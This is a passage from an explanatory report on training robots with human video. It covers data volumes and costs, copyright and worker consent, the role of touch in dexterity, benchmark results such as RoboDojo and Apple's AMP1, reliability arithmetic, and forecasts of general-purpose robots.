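Other companies have announced similar totals. Memories.ai, a startup that sells first-person video, reported more than a million hours in its platform's first month and is aiming for 10 million by March 2027 (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*). JD plans to collect 10 million hours within two years with the help of up to 600,000 people, or about 17 hours each. These are the companies' own figures and targets. Buyers' requests have grown just as quickly. Yao Maoqing, who runs Mifeng, a data company spun off from the robot maker AgiBot, says customers were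 asking for around 10,000 hours in early 2025 and now ask for 10 million (张, 2026, *机器人开始向更多人类买数据*). He adds that the market already has too much footage of people folding clothes. Customers increasingly want footage of skilled work such as plumbing, car repair and hairdressing.

### Collections anyone can download

Some of the purchased video is public. Build AI's *Egocentric-100K* offers 100,405 hours of factory work under a license that allows commercial use. Each worker contributed about seven hours, and the typical clip lasts three minutes, much longer than HumanNet's. Build AI also supplies the calibration of every worker's camera, so users don't have to estimate the focal length.

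The main drawback is that the pictures are only 456 pixels wide. The example calibration gives a focal length of about 138 pixels, so a finger 1.6 cm wide and 50 cm from the lens covers about four pixels (138 × 1.6 / 50). That may be enough resolution to follow a wrist, but it leaves little detail for estimating how each finger bends. A larger release, Egocentric-1M, followed in April 2026 with about a million hours, according to Labellerr's *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026*.

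NVIDIA's Human-1M, from November 2026, has richer labels. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the company released 100,000 hours of first-person video with continuous head and hand tracking and descriptions in words. It kept the other 900,000 hours of its collection private. The public part is about 120 times as large as EgoDex, so outside researchers should be able to test whether accurate labels at this scale help more than extra hours of video with estimated labels.

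### What an hour costs

Recording a person is cheap, but preparing the recording for training may cost several times as much. An unnamed industry expert told the newsletter ChinaTalk that an hour costs about 100 yuan to capture and 500 to 700 to prepare, according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits*. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* gives a going rate of 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour for robot recordings in China and a wide range for AgiBot's labor costs.

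| One hour of data in China | Yuan | Approximate dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing first-person video | 100 | 15 |
| Preparing that video for training | 500 to 700 | 75 to 105 |
| Robot recordings, going rate | 500 to 1,000 | 75 to 150 |
| Robot recordings, AgiBot's labor alone | 265 to 2,244 | 40 to 340 |

On these figures, fully prepared human video costs about as much as robot data, contrary to the usual claim that video is far cheaper. The comparison is rough because the video estimates come from one anonymous person, the robot-data factories may be selling below cost, and the robot price may not cover the same amount of preparation.

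Teleoperation wastes a lot of labor. He He, a JD executive, said that a year earlier an operator had to work eight hours to produce one usable hour of data (张, 2026, *时薪45元，“数据零工”来了！数据采集正在走向全民众包*). At the 21 to 26 yuan an hour that collectors earn, eight hours of work comes to about 170 to 210 yuan in wages, before the cost of the robot. Leju, a Chinese manufacturer, sold its humanoids for an average of about 308,000 yuan each in 2025, and 45% of that product line's revenue came from buyers who wanted the robots for data collection.

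Human video becomes much cheaper when software does nearly all the preparation. In *HumanScale*, Ma and colleagues describe filtering and labeling as a one-time computing cost that developers can automate. If a GPU processes ten frames a second and costs $3 an hour to rent, labeling an hour of video at 30 frames a second takes three GPU-hours and costs $9, so a million hours would cost $9 million.

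Training once on the video could cost less than labeling it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Suppose a model with 5 billion parameters turns each second of video into 1,000 tokens. An hour of video is then 3.6 million tokens, and training on it takes 6 × 5 billion × 3.6 million, or about 10¹⁷, operations. A GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish in about four and a half minutes, at a cost of roughly 23 cents. Larger models, finer video and repeated passes could raise the cost a hundredfold, and developers also pay for many failed experiments. Even so, the cost of computing doesn't seem to be what keeps small teams from training models of this size on existing collections.

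The $9 estimate is about a tenth of the expert's figure for preparation, and human checking probably accounts for much of the difference. Rick Zhuang of NVIDIA told Shao that people must still review labels when objects are partly hidden or it is unclear where one action ends and the next begins. Customers also ask for different things, and EconoTimes notes that vendors can find it hard to resell video prepared for one buyer. Yao believes robotics will eventually need 100 million hours. Capturing that much at 100 yuan an hour would cost about $1.5 billion, and preparing it at the expert's prices would cost another $7.5 billion to $10.5 billion.

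### Permission to use scraped video

YouTube's terms have long required outsiders to get permission before downloading videos or collecting them with automated tools. In December 2024 the company added a setting that lets creators allow other companies to train on their videos, but it is off by default. A team that scrapes the site therefore risks a dispute with YouTube as well as with the people who made the videos.

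American courts began to rule on AI training in 2025, in cases about text. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a judge rejected the defense of fair use, an exception to copyright, for a legal research tool that competed with the source of its data. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup decided that training a language model on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the writers who sued had shown too little evidence of harm to their sales, but he wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

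The argument about lost sales seems weaker against a robot. A policy trained on cooking videos, for example, produces movements, which nobody will watch instead of the videos. The argument is harder to dismiss for a world-action model, because developers build these on video generators, whose output can compete with the footage they learned from. The Anthropic case also suggests that a court could find a company's training lawful and still hold it liable for how it obtained its copies.

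Commissioned video avoids most of this, because the company can buy the rights from the person who films. But that person can't consent for everyone else in the video. Deng and Zhou warn that first-person recordings may show bystanders, private documents, computer screens and confidential ways of working. Third-person videos may show people in their homes who never expected the footage to be used for machine learning. Deng and Zhou recommend reviewing licenses, removing sensitive material and restricting access where necessary.

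Humaid's *EgoViz-120* (2026) is a small public collection made with more care for privacy. The people wearing the cameras agreed to the recording and its release, and software blurred the faces of everyone in view. Blurring faces doesn't hide voices, letters on a table or the inside of someone's home, and a recording is difficult to withdraw once thousands of people have downloaded it.

### Working for the camera

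The garment worker in the 虎嗅 report wears a head-mounted camera while she sews, which she finds tiring after a while. Her factory pays her an extra 10 yuan ($1.50) an hour for it, and nearly all of her colleagues now wear one too. According to the report, many of the workers don't much care where the video goes and know only that they earn a little more. This is hard to call informed consent, especially since workers may find it difficult to refuse an employer who hands out cameras to a whole factory floor. They may also be helping to train machines that could do their jobs, for a one-time payment and no share in the result.

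Pay for recording training data varies widely. In *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings*, an article for Rest of World, Zhou (2026) describes a woman in her fifties in China who films her chores for six hours a day at 20 yuan ($3) an hour. She values the job because she can do it while caring for her family. Mifeng has offered 45 yuan an hour. In the United States, Figure's *Helix Data Creator* job advertisement offers at least $30 an hour, ten times what the woman in China earns. In *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India*, Hadid (2026) reports that people across India also film household chores for AI companies.

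### Who has the advantage

Google is in the strongest position to use existing video. It owns YouTube, and Omdia describes YouTube's content as the backbone of the video data for Google's Gemini models. Google can also search the whole site, while outsiders have to find videos through keywords and channels. This matters because useful videos may have few viewers. Omdia estimates that the least-watched 99% of videos get 9% of the viewing time, and a rarely watched recording of someone repairing a washing machine could be more useful for training a robot than a popular music video. Google's advantage is greatest for third-person footage, which is useful for whole-body movement and for learning how tasks unfold. It is smaller for first-person video of manipulation, because a competitor can buy more of that in a few months than HumanNet's crawl found.

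Countries with many factory workers have a different advantage. A manufacturer in China can record skilled people doing real work for little more than the wages it already pays, and Chinese robot makers and data companies are nearby to use the recordings. Recording the same jobs in the United States would cost much more, and some of them hardly exist there anymore. But a country doesn't necessarily control the recordings made there. Figure's app launched with users in 108 countries, and the company planned to spend more than $1 billion on data and computing over the following year.

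Companies already make money selling the recordings. Maxinsights, which pays people to film cooking and cleaning, increased its annualized revenue from $1 million to $250 million in a year, according to 钛媒体's *对话Maxinsights*. Memories.ai's customers include three of the top five AI laboratories, so a developer without a video platform or a factory can still buy data.

Smaller teams can now download more first-person video from public releases than almost any published experiment has used. These teams are at a greater disadvantage when they need something specific, such as wrist-camera footage of a plumber at work, because someone has to pay for that recording and its owner has little reason to share it.

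## What does video leave out, and how far are these robots from general-purpose work?

Video of people shows how their hands move but not what their hands feel. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that companies such as Figure and Tesla will therefore fail to teach humanoid robots manual skills from video. Brooks cofounded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and his current company builds wheeled robots for warehouses, so he has a commercial stake in the question as well as decades of experience. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do people's manual jobs equally well and more cheaply within decades.

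### Brooks's case for touch

Speech recognition, image labeling and language models all improved dramatically once networks learned from large amounts of data, and many people hope that enough video will do the same for robots' dexterity. Brooks replies that in all three cases engineers first put the data into a suitable form. For speech, they divided the sound into frequency bands, using methods that grew out of telephone engineers' work on which parts of a signal a listener needs. No comparable technology exists for recording and replaying what a hand feels, so Brooks thinks most developers are collecting the wrong data.

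A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, with her fingertips numbed by an anesthetic, she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long.

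She still managed to light the match, however. She could see it and feel forces through her muscles and the rest of her hand, and she had a lifetime of practice with normal touch. The videos show that losing touch makes delicate work slow and unreliable, but Brooks goes further, claiming that visual data alone "can't possibly be enough" to teach dexterity.

### What robots can do without touch

EgoScale's syringe task is a good test of that claim. The robot had to pick up a syringe, draw liquid from one tube, inject it into another and throw the syringe away. In another task, it unscrewed bottle caps. Zheng and colleagues gave the policy images from three cameras, the robot's joint readings and an instruction, but no touch readings. Two of the cameras faced the palms and showed the fingers up close.

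With 20,000 hours of human video, the average completion score over five tasks was 0.71. The robot can't have scored zero on both the syringe and bottle tasks, because even perfect scores on the other three would then give an average of only 0.60. But the scores give partial credit, and the robot also learned from 100 teleoperated demonstrations of each of these two tasks. In the separate test with one robot demonstration per bottle, failures often came from an unstable grip after the cap was off, which touch sensors might help a robot correct. The team didn't test touch sensors, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would help.

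Cameras and joint readings give some indirect information about force. If a finger stops before reaching its commanded position, for example, it has probably hit something. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robot can use such clues. Its system, Apple's AMP1, lets a general AI model such as Claude Opus 5.5 control a robot arm by writing short programs, checking the result of each before writing the next. When a shelf outside the cameras' view blocked the arm, the model inferred that the shelf was there from the gap between the commanded and actual positions. It also sorted metal brackets by weight using a balance scale. To lift a heavy drill, it closed the gripper just below the head, so that the head rested on the fingers and the grip didn't depend on friction.

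Such workarounds count against Brooks's strongest claim, but they are slow and don't suit every task. Human fingertips detect a slip as it begins, but AMP1 can't change a movement partway through. Bagherieh and colleagues acknowledge that a slipping object may need a faster response.

### Adding touch to the training data

Several projects now record touch along with video. *TouchWorld* (2026) starts with first-person video recorded while sensors measured the pressure across people's palms. The robot's sensors are laid out differently, so the researchers convert both sets of readings into images. A model based on the video generator Wan2.2 learns from the human recordings to predict what a scene will look like and where the hand will feel pressure. It then learns from 10 hours of robot demonstrations.

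*Human-Centric Transferable Tactile Pre-Training for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a model that takes in recent touch readings and predicts both future readings and its own movements. Ma and colleagues cite Being-H0.8 as another model that learns to predict both pictures and touch. Being-H0.8's predecessor, *Being-H0.7* (2026), uses only cameras and already scores 99.2 out of 100 on the standard LIBERO tasks, so such tests can't show what touch contributes.

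These projects partly answer Brooks's complaint that nobody records touch, although a pressure map omits much of what skin senses, such as stretching and temperature. The projects also need new recordings from people wearing sensors. To use existing video, software would have to infer contact from the images. *DexHLM* (2026) tested two models on this task without training them for it. On a score that penalizes both missed contacts and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the smaller model scored 0 and the larger one 0.435. Training on matched video and touch recordings should help, and *Ego2Contact* (2026) pursues the same idea for robots. But software can recover only forces that leave a visible trace.

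### Failures, intentions and different bodies

Video contains few examples of how to recover from the errors robots typically make, because people usually edit out their failed attempts before posting and skilled workers seldom make those errors. Yuke Zhu, who leads a robotics team at NVIDIA, told a conference in June 2026 that data from failures is very useful for improving a policy, as 陈 (2026) reported in *UT Austin朱玉可：人形机器人的数据困局怎么破*.

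A video also doesn't show what people intend. Someone who moves a bottle may want it in a particular place or may only want it out of the way. HumanWAM-Goal, the model by Ma and colleagues that receives a picture of the desired result, avoids part of this problem by treating later frames as goals. In 40% of its training examples, the goal picture came from two to eight seconds later in the video. In another 40%, it came from the end of the recording or of a step in the task, and the remaining 20% had no goal picture. The trained model could put a bottle on the table or on top of a block, depending on the picture it received. But a picture can't convey every requirement, such as how tight a lid should be.

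Some movements are safe for a person but not for a machine. Washing dishes would ruin a robot hand that wasn't waterproof. A person can brush against a table without harm, but a stiff robot arm may push hard enough to trigger an emergency stop. Most of AMP1's difficulties on a real robot came from collisions with the table, with the walls of a bin or between parts of the robot. The software's simplified model of the arm omitted its cables and camera mounts, and no video of people could have shown those parts. AMP1 succeeded in 94 of 108 trials if any emergency stop ended the attempt, and in 104 if the system could clear the error and try again.

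### Unfamiliar tasks on a real robot

A general-purpose robot would have to do jobs that nobody had demonstrated to it. When Ma and colleagues tested HumanWAM-Goal on 20 such tasks, using a wheeled, two-armed Astribot S1, adding human video raised the success rate from 20.0% to 30.5%. The robot completed 16 of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, up from 10 without the video. Results varied widely from task to task.

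| Task | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp and shake a bottle | 60% | 90% |
| Place a block on a tray | 10% | 50% |
| Stack blocks | 0% | 30% |
| Grasp and lift a block | 80% | 30% |
| Open a hardcover book | 0% | 0% |
| Plug a cable into a power strip | 0% | 0% |

With ten attempts per task, luck explains some of these changes. The fall in lifting a block may also reflect the mix of training data, because a version trained on equal numbers of human and robot examples in each step succeeded nine times out of ten. No version plugged in the cable, which fits Brooks's argument because the task involves pushing against resistance, but it also requires precise positioning. No version opened the book either, and that takes little force, so a missing sense of touch can't explain all the failures.

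These were short tabletop tasks, and the robot received a picture of the desired result. A 30.5% success rate under those conditions is far below what general-purpose work requires, even though human video clearly helped.

### RoboDojo

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder benchmark with 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The tasks test precision, memory, long sequences of steps, and the ability to follow unfamiliar instructions and work in changed scenes. In one memory task, an object passes on a conveyor belt and disappears, and the robot later has to pick out a matching one. In another, the robot watches a second robot put objects into a basket and has to repeat the order.

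| System | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| AMP1+ after practice | 84.1% | Bagherieh and colleagues |
| Expert human operators | 76.0% | Chen and colleagues |
| Q0-Preview, the leaderboard's top entry on November 6, 2026 | 68.9% | Bagherieh and colleagues |
| AMP1+ before practice | 26.4% | Bagherieh and colleagues |
| HumanWAM-Vanilla | 14.2% | Ma and colleagues |
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, the top entry on July 3, 2026 | 8.8% | Chen and colleagues |
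| π0.5 | 6.9% | Chen and colleagues |

The top leaderboard score rose from 8.8% to 68.9% in four months, so any judgment about what robots can't do may go out of date quickly, at least in simulation.

HumanWAM-Vanilla shows what human video contributed to one of these scores. Ma and colleagues pretrained it on 50,000 hours of human video and no robot data, then gave it 100 robot demonstrations for each of 34 tasks. It succeeded in 33.0% of attempts at long tasks and 20.5% at tasks requiring precision, but only 6.0% at memory tasks. It succeeded in 1.5% of attempts at tasks with unfamiliar instructions, for which it had no demonstrations. Ma and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the model's lack of special components for memory and reasoning. More video of hands probably wouldn't supply those components.

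On RoboDojo, the success rate was 1.7% in scenes with random changes, compared with 22.3% in standard scenes. This is surprising, because human video helped most in changed scenes on the easier RoboTwin benchmark. RoboDojo's scenes are more cluttered, with up to 25 extra objects instead of 10, so the advantage from human video measured on RoboTwin may not extend to a messy kitchen.

The human operators, experts with more than 1,000 hours of practice each, succeeded in 76.0% of attempts. They controlled the simulated robot through virtual reality, which probably gave them little or no sense of what its grippers touched. Many of these tasks therefore seem possible without touch, although the operators had learned to handle objects using touch.

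Scores on real robots are also low. Chen and colleagues ran Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model on 18 real tasks, and it succeeded in 12.8% of 180 attempts. The model dates from 2025, so the result doesn't measure the company's latest work.

### General AI models as robot controllers

AMP1 reaches much higher success rates without robot demonstrations or video collected for robots. Bagherieh and colleagues compared it with π0.5 and the world-action model FLUX 3 Action on 12 real tabletop tasks, such as nesting cups and putting away every tool except the hammer.

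| System | Successes in 108 trials | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|
| AMP1 with Claude Opus 5.5 | 104 | 280 seconds |
| FLUX 3 Action | 49 | 44 seconds |
| π0.5 | 30 | 62 seconds |

Apple chose the tasks, and a controller error ended an attempt by the other two systems but not by AMP1. Even without that advantage, AMP1 succeeded 94 times. It also did better on RoboLab-120, a public simulated benchmark, where it succeeded 85.6% of the time with Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the controller, compared with 49.2% for the best VLA on the leaderboard and 42.9% for the best WAM.

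The other two policies often picked up the wrong object, sometimes the one the instruction excluded. They also kept trying to grasp things the gripper couldn't hold. When an upturned bowl was too wide to grasp, AMP1 slid a plate up against the bin the bowl was on, then pushed the bowl off the edge and onto the plate. Much of the difference therefore came from understanding the task and choosing a workable method. The general models may have learned some of this from videos of people in their training data, but AMP1 needed no hand tracking or retargeting to use that knowledge.

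AMP1 has its own weaknesses. On average, the robot spent 211 of the 280 seconds waiting for the model to reason. It used a two-fingered gripper, and most scenes stayed still while the model was working. The results show that a general model can reliably pick, push and place objects, but not that it can handle a syringe or catch a falling cup.

### Reliability

Even a high success rate may not be enough for a job with many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing n steps is

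P = pⁿ.

A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes a 20-step job 36% of the time, because 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. With 99.9% success per step, it completes the job 98% of the time. To finish 90% of such jobs, it needs to succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time.

The ability to recover changes this calculation. Suppose a robot notices a failed step and gets back into position to repeat it with probability r, and tries only once more. Each step then succeeds with probability

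p + (1 − p)rp.

With p = 0.95 and r = 0.9, this is about 99.3%, and the chance of finishing all 20 steps rises from 36% to 86%. A robot that recovers well can therefore be useful even if its first attempts sometimes fail. But it can't retry after some mistakes, such as dropping a glass.

A robot's success rate also depends on how success is defined. Dyna Robotics reports that its older model, DYNA-1, and its newer one, DYNA-2, both completed a task 99.9% of the time, but DYNA-2's work met the customer's quality standard 1.55 times as often. Since DYNA-2's pass rate can't exceed 100%, at most 65% of DYNA-1's work met the standard, even though nearly all of it counted as complete.

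At another customer's site, where the models worked without further training, 87% of DYNA-2's work passed the quality check, compared with 46% for DYNA-1. If a robot does one job every two minutes for eight hours, an 87% pass rate leaves about 31 unacceptable results a day, down from about 130 at 46%. At 99.9%, there would be about one every four days. Having 31 failures a day might be tolerable for folding towels in a laundry, but it wouldn't be for filling syringes in a hospital.

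The announcement doesn't name the task at the new site or give the number of attempts. DYNA-2 also has a different design from DYNA-1 (a WAM rather than a VLA), so the improvement can't all be credited to its million hours of human video. The result does show that a robot pretrained on human video can do useful work in a new place, if it has already been trained to do that kind of work.

### What practice adds

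An audience member asked Zhu how robots could reach 90% success in a particular field. He said they need both pretraining, which gives a model breadth, and further training on high-quality data from the field, which gives it depth. Practice can provide some of that data, including the failures that video leaves out.

Robots also learn from practice how hard their hands must push. The motion recordings that Yang and colleagues used contained no forces, but their policies could find the right ones through reinforcement learning in simulation. Walking robots learn to balance in much the same way.

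AMP1+, an extended version of Apple's system, practices without changing the AI model. It tries a RoboDojo task up to 48 times with the objects in different places, and is told only whether each attempt succeeded. After every few attempts, the model compares what happened and revises a folder of notes and code. Bagherieh and colleagues ran this process five times from scratch for each task and kept the most successful run. On new arrangements of the same tasks, the success rate rose from 26.4% to 84.1%.

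One task was to stand a mahjong tile at the end of a row. The instruction didn't specify that the tile had to be the right way up, and before practice the system succeeded in 10% of attempts. The model then compared the final camera images from a failed and a successful attempt, found that the symbol was upside down in the failed one, and recorded which end of the tile was the top. After it had also learned when to open the gripper, it succeeded in every test. A person watching a video of the game might have guessed the rule, but the results of the robot's attempts confirmed it.

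Lessons from one task also helped with others. In a separate test, the system attempted each of the 42 tasks once and kept notes only on general lessons, such as the limits of the robot's reach and how to work without depth sensing. This raised its success rate across all the tasks to 57.6%. The notes worked for other models too. Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, reached 42.7% with notes written by Opus 5.5, compared with 19.8% after its own practice.

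All of this practice took place in simulation, where the computer resets the scene and checks the result. On a real robot, someone usually has to do both, and failed attempts can damage the robot or its surroundings. Simulation avoids these problems, but it depends on how well the simulator models contact, which is also what video gives the least information about.

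## How should human video change forecasts of general-purpose robots?

Forecasters use "general-purpose robot" to mean very different things, including a robot that does most household chores, one that can take over a factory worker's job, and millions of robots in use. Human video should speed up the arrival of household robots most, because a robot in a home keeps encountering unfamiliar rooms and objects, and video has helped most in those conditions. A factory can arrange the work around the robot, so the ability to handle variety matters less there. Putting millions of robots into use also requires parts, factories and buyers, which video doesn't supply.

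### Three targets

In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI of what robots can do without human control, Rivière and Denain (2026) estimate that a robot that folds laundry and cleans with more than 90% reliability would open a large consumer market, even at about $20,000. That is a lower bar than doing most household chores. In February 2026, folding laundry and tidying were the household tasks closest to real use, because Physical Intelligence's models had done them in unfamiliar homes. Robots had also grilled meat and made a sandwich, but none had attempted a complete recipe such as pasta. More recently, Figure's robots completed whole tasks 56% of the time in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026).

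A robot replaces a factory worker if it does the job at one position well enough that nobody has to stand there. In warehouses, robots already pick and place varied items with over 99% reliability, but they were still far from being able to connect cables inside a PC case or assemble flat-pack furniture. Speed also seems to matter in factories, although Rivière and Denain consider it a minor obstacle because a robot can work 20 hours a day. By their own figures, robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, so in 20 hours they do what a person does in two to seven. To match a person's eight-hour shift, a robot can be at most 2.5 times slower.

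Forecasts of when robots will number in the millions depend on the type of robot. According to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), factories already make about 33 million wheeled robots a year, but most of them are vacuum cleaners. It is uncertain when robots with arms will reach such numbers.

### What forecasters expect

Most published forecasts come from small groups, and several predate the advances of 2026. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has a 2024 question about reliable household robots. It also has *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), about robots for domestic tasks, and *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*. The question closest to human video is whether a general-purpose robot that learns from video will be on sale for under $20,000 before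 2030. Users of the prediction market Manifold bet on *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030?* *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarizes the largest survey of AI researchers, from 2023.

| Target | Estimate | When made | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, general household robot | August 2032 (range April 2029 to June 2038) | October 2025 | Metaculus |
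| Reliable, general household robot before 2030 | 49% | December 2025 | Manifold |
| Robot that learns tasks from video, under $20,000, before 2030 | 45%, later 74% | October 2025, July 2026 | Metaculus |
| Robots build a PC unaided | August 2030 | June 2026 | Metaculus |
| Robots build a small house unaided | August 2032 | December 2026 | Metaculus |
| Domestic humanoids sold before 2031 | 3.47 million | October 2025 | Metaculus |
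| Full automation of labor | 2116 | 2023 | Survey of AI researchers |

The two estimates for a household robot were made only two months apart, but the Manifold one implies a 50% chance by about the start of 2030, over two years before the Metaculus median. The sales forecast is harder to reconcile with that median, because together they imply that people will buy millions of domestic humanoids before a reliable one exists. Only 23 people contributed to the sales forecast and 53 to the household one.

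The rise from 45% to 74% may overstate how much forecasters updated on learning from video, because they list unclear resolution criteria among the factors that raise the probability. Many robots already cost less than $20,000, and one that learned a few simple tasks from clips might meet the criteria.

The survey's date for full automation is also hard to use. The researchers' median had been 2164 a year earlier, so it moved by 48 years. They had to predict both when machines could do the work and when employers would adopt them.

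The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and skilled amateur forecasters, but its headline questions don't isolate robots. Its "rapid progress" scenario for 2030 includes both robots that do chores in any home faster and more reliably than people and AI that writes award-winning novels and performs as well as top executives. Someone who expects excellent home robots but mediocre novels has no good way to answer. Economists gave the scenario a 14% chance (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*), and AI experts gave it 23% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the expert panel had to predict which scenario its own members would choose in 2030, and that even the slowest option assumed a lot of progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their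 AI Timelines* (2026) reports the institute's later forecast of artificial general intelligence, which has a median of 2050 among experts but covers only non-physical work.

Market researchers also disagree about how many humanoids companies will ship. Interact Analysis expects just over 700,000 in 2035, according to Robotics 24/7's *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15 billion by 2035* (2026). I-Connect007 reports that Berg Insight expects shipments to grow 63.7% a year, from 16,000 in 2026 to 26 million in 2040, but at that rate they would reach only 16 million by 2040. The figures are consistent if 16,000 is the total for 2025, as Denain and Rivière estimate. Shipments in 2035 would then be about 2.2 million, three times Interact Analysis's figure.

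### How earlier predictions turned out

Companies' production targets are a poor guide. Agility Robotics aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year at its American factory, but Denain and Rivière put its output at 150 to 500, at most 5% of the target. Unitree aimed to ship 20,000 humanoids in 2026 after about 5,500 in 2025, and 1X planned to deliver its NEO home robot to customers by late 2026, according to *Humanoid robotics*, a web page that collects company announcements. It is too early to tell whether Unitree will meet its target. 1X sells NEO with remote supervision, so even an on-time delivery wouldn't provide the autonomous helper that most forecasters have in mind. Forecasters do discount such plans. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave Tesla an 18% chance of mass-producing humanoids by the end of 2027.

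Skeptics have underestimated investment in humanoid robots. State of AI, which publishes an annual report on the industry, predicted that this investment would trail off, but it rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. Its review of that prediction, *Why we were wrong about humanoids*, adds that its doubts about deployment may still prove right. Robotics companies of all kinds raised $31.8 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *19 robotics companies to watch* (2026). That will pay for a lot of data and hardware, but it reflects what investors expect and isn't evidence of what robots can do.

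Robot benchmark scores have risen faster than most people expected. The top score on RoboDojo, for example, rose nearly eightfold in four months. Forecasts of how well robots will do in tests therefore seem to need a different correction from forecasts of how many robots will be at work.

### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known argument that general-purpose robots are far away comes from *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) by Ken Goldberg, a UC Berkeley roboticist and cofounder of Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines. Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings. At that rate of collection, he writes, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000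 years.

Potter's estimate of the language data is reasonable for recent models. At 300 tokens a minute, the reading speed Todd uses in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, 100,000 years of nonstop reading is about 16 trillion tokens, and Potter reports that the biggest models train on tens of trillions. But GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, was trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 1,900 years of reading. If robots only need as much data as GPT-3, the gap is about 50 times smaller.

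The prediction of 100,000 years also assumes that collection never speeds up. If people collected one year of data in the first year and doubled the amount each year, the total would pass 100,000 years in the seventeenth year. In August, users of Figure's app were already uploading human video at a rate of 1,800 years of footage per year.

Goldberg's 100,000 years is 876 million hours, and a million hours of video is 114 years. How much of the gap video closes depends on how useful an hour of it is compared with an hour of robot data. Deng and Zhou's result suggests that an hour of human video is equivalent to about a tenth of an hour of robot data, while other studies found human video at least as useful as robot data after robot-specific training. The table compares both values with Goldberg's figure and with a GPT-3-sized dataset of 16.7 million hours.

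| Human video | Goldberg's gap, counted fully | Goldberg's gap, at one tenth | GPT-3's size, counted fully | GPT-3's size, at one tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million hours (DYNA-2) | 0.1% | 0.01% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 10 million hours (JD's target) | 1.1% | 0.1% | 60% | 6% |
| 25 million hours (1% of YouTube) | 2.9% | 0.3% | 150% | 15% |
| 100 million hours (Yao's estimate of the eventual need) | 11% | 1.1% | 600% | 60% |

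Even 100 million hours would leave most of the gap open by Goldberg's measure. By the other measure, planned collections could close it within a few years if human video counts in full. The choice of measure matters more than the tenfold disagreement about how much an hour of human video is worth.

If human video helps only with pretraining, it could replace most of the broad data, but developers would still need recordings of the target robot. Suppose a robot must learn 1,000 tasks from 100 demonstrations each, and each demonstration takes the 141 seconds of labor that Xu and colleagues measured for *λ0*. The total is about 3,900 hours, which 50 people could record in two weeks. Collecting enough hours would then hardly be a problem, but the robot may still not work well. HumanWAM-Vanilla had as many demonstrations per task and failed most of its attempts on RoboDojo.

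Goldberg's own company, Ambi, shows why hours of data are a poor measure of progress toward general-purpose robots. Its machines collected 22 years of data in four years of sorting packages, far more than the largest dataset in his comparison, but that data isn't expected to teach a robot to cook. Goldberg still recommends starting with such narrow jobs. Conventional engineering makes the robots reliable enough to sell, their work produces data, and the data helps them learn related tasks. Ambi's robots went from sorting to stacking.

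He was more pessimistic about online video, because he thought software would not recover precise finger and object motion from it in the foreseeable future. Software still can't do this reliably, but even imprecise motion labels have helped in experiments since then. Robots can also draw directly on the 100,000 years of text and images. In September 2026, OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.48% of attempts on RoboDojo, more than any of the 40 trained robot policies then on the leaderboard (*An Unexpected Robot Policy*, 2026). The data gap is much larger for fine movement than for understanding a task and choosing what to do.

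### From one useful robot to millions

Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. If that continued, factories would make 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend, because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing instead of useful work.

Price may not be the main obstacle. Todd assumes that a humanoid costs $100,000 and that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%. The cost would fall to $20,000 after about seven doublings, when companies would be making around 1.5 million a year. Unitree already sells a basic humanoid for about $16,000. It is unclear whether a robot at that price can have hands that are both capable and durable.

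The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that slow a motor's rotation and increase its turning force. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers, one of the main types. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry used any. Complex hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. This may be a drawback of training on human video, because detailed finger motion transfers most easily to humanlike hands, which are the hardest to mass-produce.

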